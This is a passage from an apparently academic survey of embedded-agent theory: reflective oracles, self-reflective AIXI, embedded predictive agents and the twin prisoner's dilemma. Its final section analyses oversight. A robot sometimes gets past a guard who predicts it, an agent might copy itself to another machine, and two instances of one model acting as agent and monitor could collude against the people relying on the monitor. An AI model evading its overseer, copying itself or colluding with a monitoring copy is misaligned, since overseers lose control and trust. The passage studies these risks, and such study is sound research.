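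In matching pennies, players who care little about later rounds end up showing each side about half the time. A Bayesian player never needs to randomise, and does so here only because both sides have exactly the same expected value, which leaves the choice to the oracle. Foster and Young had argued that such ties are too fragile to rely on. Adding a small random real number to each payoff removes the ties with probability one, and the players then fail to learn to predict each other. The 2025 paper replies that its class is countable and so excludes payoffs altered by arbitrary real numbers. The theorem still covers every game whose payoffs a program can compute, which seems enough for any practical purpose.

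If the players use Thompson sampling, the probability that each is within ε of its best response tends to one, even if they don't know the game or that other players exist. An agent using this method picks one environment at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then picks again. An agent that uses Thompson sampling explores more than a purely Bayesian agent, so it may also take more risks that cannot be undone.

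These agents are limit-computable for a suitable choice of oracle, which means a program can make successive guesses about how they will act that converge on the right answer. Wyeth and Hutter see this as a strong advantage of the reflective version of AIXI, since the original is known to be limit-computable only if nearly optimal actions are allowed. The reflective version still assumes unlimited computing power.

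The assumption that all the players consult the same oracle is more awkward. There are many reflective oracles, and they can differ wherever the definition does not fix their answers. The 2025 paper admits that a shared oracle is hard to justify for separate agents, though it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of one mind. The assumption matters less for an overseer who does not predict the agent exactly. If an ordinary program could reproduce the overseer's behaviour, the agent's hypotheses already include that program, whether or not the overseer has an oracle.

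### Self-reflective AIXI

Wyeth built an embedded agent, self-reflective AIXI, from these parts. It has one joint model ξ, a simplicity-weighted mixture of programs with a reflective oracle, which predicts actions and percepts alike. In each cycle it takes the action a that maximises

expected value under ξ of (γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + …), given the history and a

where the factors γ discount later rewards. Like Self-AIXI, it optimises only its present action and predicts the later ones.

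This helps the robot in the radioactive room. AIXI kept going back because it planned to clean, although radiation turned most of its decisions to clean into smashing. Self-reflective AIXI predicts what it will do in the room from what it has done there before, so it values another visit at about 0.1, less than the 0.3 it can earn outside, and stays away. It doesn't need the recalculated history that hardened AIXI uses.

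Self-reflective AIXI copes less well with a fault that consistently swaps two actions. If deciding to clean the room always leads to smashing the equipment and vice versa, hardened AIXI can learn to decide on smashing, so that the room gets cleaned. Self-reflective AIXI chooses the action it wants to appear in the history, so it decides to clean and smashes the equipment every time. It does learn to avoid the room, but then earns 0.3 outside instead of 1 for cleaning. Wyeth thinks this behavior is fairly reasonable, because a decision theory should identify the best action for an agent that controls what it does. That view of decision theory is defensible, but an engineer would still prefer hardened AIXI here because it gets the room cleaned.

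Wyeth argues that if a fault is random and always leaves every action some fixed minimum chance of occurring, the agent's estimates of its actions' values converge on the true values, which account for the fault. The argument assumes that programs with access to the oracle can compute the environment, the policy and the fault.

Wyeth also compares the joint model with a dualistic one that keeps separate mixtures for the environment and the agent's policy, as Self-AIXI does. With reflective oracles, the probabilities the two models give to any history differ by at most a constant factor, because each model contains the other. Together, the two separate mixtures form a program that uses the oracle, so the joint mixture gives that program some weight. Conversely, the joint model's predictions of percepts are a hypothesis in the environment mixture, and its predictions of actions are a hypothesis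 in the policy mixture. For example, if the joint model gives the separate pair a weight of 2^−30, its total log loss exceeds the pair's by at most 30 bits, however long the history.

An agent that starts with separate mixtures can therefore approximately learn that it is embedded, and one that starts with a joint model can learn that it is not. This does not hold for AIXI's ordinary hypotheses, where the joint model can fail to learn even a world that only copies. The constant may still matter early on, and it limits errors only about the history that actually occurs. Two models can make the same predictions about everything the agent has done but different ones about what would follow from an action it has never tried.

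Wyeth's self-trust theorem was meant to show when this agent is nearly optimal, but he has marked it as broken. He doubts that it is true as stated, though he thinks a special kind of "cooperative" oracle might repair it.

### Whole universes as hypotheses

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, published by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google in November 2025, develops a similar agent into a theory of how embedded agents behave together. Its hypotheses are universes. A universe λ gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its percepts, so it describes the agent, its surroundings and any other agents in them. With ρ for the weighted average of all the universes, the agent updates its weights twice in each cycle:

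w(λ | history, a) = w(λ | history) · λ(a | history) / ρ(a | history)

w(λ | history, a, e) = w(λ | history, a) · λ(e | history, a) / ρ(e | history, a)

The agent updates its beliefs first after it acts and again after it receives a percept. Its action can therefore change what it believes about the rest of the world, including other agents.

Meulemans and colleagues justify this by functional similarity, meaning that different agents often run partly the same procedures. Two AI systems may share a base model or have found the same solution to a common problem. A preference for simple hypotheses favours universes where agents share procedures. A universe with two copies of a 100-bit program takes little more than 100 bits to describe, while one with two unrelated 100-bit programs takes about 200. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under the universal prior, an agent's beliefs about itself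 and its environment are always linked to some degree.

The similarity within a universe is the ratio of its weight to the weight it would have if the agent's policy and its environment were independent. If the policy and environment each have a weight of 1/8 but their combination has 1/16 instead of 1/64, the similarity is a factor of 4, or two bits. The upper limit on the agent's total surprise in that universe is then two bits lower than it would be for separate mixtures. The actual surprise need not fall, because the limit may be loose.

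The universes an agent considers must also include the agents that reason about them. Meulemans and colleagues do this with reflective oracles and with a new construction, the reflective universal inductor, which is a predictor that the programs in its own hypothesis class can use. If an agent's prior gives the true universe nonzero probability (the "grain of truth" condition), its predictions of its own behaviour and that of other agents converge to the truth along the actual course of events.

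In a repeated game where every agent sees all the moves and knows its own payoffs, the agents' behaviour gets arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each agent acts optimally given its beliefs, and what happens never contradicts those beliefs. An agent may still be wrong about what would follow from a move it never makes. The proof requires each agent to initially give every finite history positive probability, so that it has a prediction for every move it might consider.

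All these agents maximise a reward, as do self-reflective AIXI and the players in the papers on reflective oracles. The theory takes those rewards as given and describes how the agents will predict and treat one another.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The difference from ordinary game theory is clearest when an agent plays against a copy of itself. The agent's rewards are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
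|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Whatever the twin does, the agent earns 1 more by defecting, so under causal decision theory it defects. The twin does the same, and each earns 1. Under evidential decision theory, the agent takes into account that identical programs in identical positions do the same thing. It expects to earn 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates.

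Most cases fall between certainty and independence. Let c be the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent does, and d the probability that it cooperates if the agent defects. Cooperating is worth 2c and defecting is worth 3d + (1 − d), or 1 + 2d. The agent should cooperate if c − d is greater than ½. A causal agent treats c and d as equal, so it never cooperates.

Meulemans and colleagues work through a version in which two copies play repeatedly, care only about the current round and do not know at first that they are copies. Each gives a starting probability α to the other player being identical and 1 − α to its having an independently drawn policy. Suppose α is 0.2. The gap c − d then equals the current probability that the other player is a copy, so the agent cooperates once that probability is above one half:

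| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Chance that one randomly drawn policy defects throughout | Probability that the other is a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.45 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.56 | Cooperate |

The values in the second column are illustrative, and the rest follow from Bayes' rule. Each matching move is evidence that the players are copies, because one unusual policy is more probable than two drawn independently. After three rounds, both players switch to cooperation and keep cooperating.

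If the agents thought it more likely that a policy would defect forever, they might never switch. If the second column had stopped falling at 0.3, the probability of a copy would have stayed at 0.45 and both agents would have defected in every round, even though they were identical. Both outcomes are subjective embedded equilibria, and which one occurs depends on the agents' starting beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues argue that simplicity supports a large α. That seems reasonable for two instances of one AI model, but much less reasonable for a person and a machine.

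The equilibrium concept also rules out very little outside repeated games. When agents are unsure about their rewards or can see only part of what happens, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium under some set of beliefs. For example, an agent might be convinced that any change in its behaviour would be disastrous, and so never make the change that would prove it wrong. Meulemans and colleagues conclude that such agents need to explore more actively, and leave the method to future work.

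### Are an agent's own actions evidence?

Embedded agents multiply the weight of each hypothesis by λ(a | history), the probability that the hypothesis assigns to the agent's own action. Ortega's imitator uses the same formula without this factor, to avoid self-delusion.

The factor measures evidence correctly if the hypothesis describes how the agent's action actually came about. In the prize-and-frog game of Ortega and colleagues, the model's hypotheses linked each choice to the location of the prize, because the expert knew it, but the model's own choices had no such link. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that if the model can observe the location, treating its action as evidence and treating it as an intervention give the same prediction. So the dispute matters only when something relevant to both the action and the outcome is hidden from the agent.

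Embedded agents have some protection against self-delusion, because the grain of truth requirement means they must give some weight to the way they really choose. Suppose an agent gives half its weight to universes in which its choices follow the prize, as the expert's did, and half to universes in which it chooses blindly. When it opens the left box, it expects the prize with a probability of 0.75, which is too high. The first time it finds a frog, it can rule out every universe in which it knows where the prize is, and its estimate falls to the correct 0.5 from then on. A model trained only on the expert's records may have no hypothesis in which it chooses blindly. This suggests that self-delusion comes from leaving the agent's own way of choosing out of the hypotheses, and that counting actions as evidence is harmful only then.

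Ortega's rule is safer for systems trained on human records. The records never describe a machine choosing without knowing what the author knew, so a system trained on them may take a long time to learn that it is in that situation. The embedded rule is better for an agent facing a copy of itself, because the program they share is good evidence about what the copy will do. Ortega's theorem excludes worlds with such a copy anyway.

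Even between copies, a small chance of error can make defecting the better choice, depending on what the agent counts as its action. Suppose the shared program defects with probability 0.01, and each machine independently has a 0.01 chance of a fault that reverses its move. If one machine defects, the program and a local fault are equally likely explanations, so the other machine cooperates with a probability of about one half. Defecting then has an expected reward of 2.00 and cooperating 1.98, so an agent that treats its recorded move as evidence about the other machine should defect. If it instead uses its decision before any fault as evidence, cooperating has an expected reward of 1.99 and defecting 1.01, so it should cooperate.

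The problem is worse if the agent is certain that it will cooperate, because probabilities conditional on its defecting are then ordinarily undefined. Meulemans and colleagues define them as a limit, using a sequence of beliefs in which the agent's probability of defecting approaches zero. Cooperation is an equilibrium if the two players defect only together in those beliefs, but not if the agent defects only by itself. No observation could show which limit is right, because the agent never defects.

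A dualistic agent can also learn to cooperate with its twin. Meulemans and colleagues give the example of an agent with a hypothesis that the environment copies its moves. This hypothesis fits the history perfectly, so the agent comes to believe that its cooperation causes the other player to cooperate. That belief is false, but the agent behaves exactly like the embedded agent and earns the same reward. In practice, the two schools differ here in how much weight they initially give such a hypothesis, and simplicity gives a better reason to expect a copy of oneself than an environment that copies one's moves.

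### An overseer who predicts the agent

The guard and the robot from the start of this section can now predict each other. Each knows the other's program. Suppose the robot earns 1 for getting through the door, 0 for finding it locked and 0.5 for working elsewhere. Before each round, the guard asks a reflective oracle whether the probability that the robot will try the door is above 1 per cent, and locks the door if the answer is yes.

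If the robot tried the door more than 1 per cent of the time, the guard would always lock it and trying would be worth nothing. If it tried less often, the guard would never lock it and trying would be worth 1. The only consistent outcome is that the robot tries the door in 1 per cent of rounds, on average, and the guard locks it half the time, so that trying and working elsewhere are both worth 0.5. The robot then gets through about once in 200 rounds. With a threshold of 50 per cent, it would get through once in four. An overseer who can perfectly predict how likely the agent is to misbehave still can't always stop it, but a strict threshold makes misbehaviour rare.

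In this example, the robot models the guard exactly without learning anything about what the guard wants or why the door matters. Similarly, the general results show that, given a grain of truth, an agent's predictions of its overseer's behaviour converge even when the overseer is modelling the agent in return, but not that the agent learns the overseer's preferences. An overseer that rationally pursues a reward R behaves the same way as one that perversely pursues −R, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains. The predictions also converge only for the actions the agent takes. An agent that has never tried to copy itself to another machine may be unable to predict reliably whether its overseer would object.

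An agent could use its knowledge of itself to work out what a functionally similar overseer is thinking. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that agents can predict others in this way in new situations. But if the agent overestimates how much a human overseer resembles it, it will probably attribute its own aims to that person. When one instance of an AI model monitors another, the overseer is a copy of the agent. The evidential reasoning that lets twins cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma could then also let the two instances cooperate against the people who rely on the monitor, if both would gain reward by it.

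Researchers have proposed combining these agents with value learning but have not yet done so. Wyeth thinks that reflective oracles would be enough to model an assistance game between idealised agents of equal power. He calls this an interesting case to study next but gives no construction or theorem. Such a model would still need an account of how people act on their preferences.

The main result on learning from an overseer without a reward is still Ortega's theorem, in which the agent turns others' demonstrations into its own actions. The theorem allows for people who respond to the agent's actions, as long as a program could reproduce their responses. It does not cover an overseer who predicts the ideal imitator exactly, because no program can compute that imitator, and so the imitator's hypotheses would not include such an overseer. Giving the imitator a hypothesis class based on reflective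 oracles might fill this gap, but neither Ortega's proof nor the work on embedded agents does this.

All these designs still assume that the agent has actions and percepts. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's 2012 proposal, space-time embedded intelligence, describes several degrees of embedding. In the most extreme, the agent is only a collection of bits on the memory tape of the machine that computes its environment. The agent's own thinking, radiation that flips some of its bits and an overseer who rewrites them are then all events of the same kind. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. For such an agent to learn from an overseer, someone would first have to specify which changes to the tape count as examples of right behaviour. Pyinya's general ACI leaves the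 same question open.
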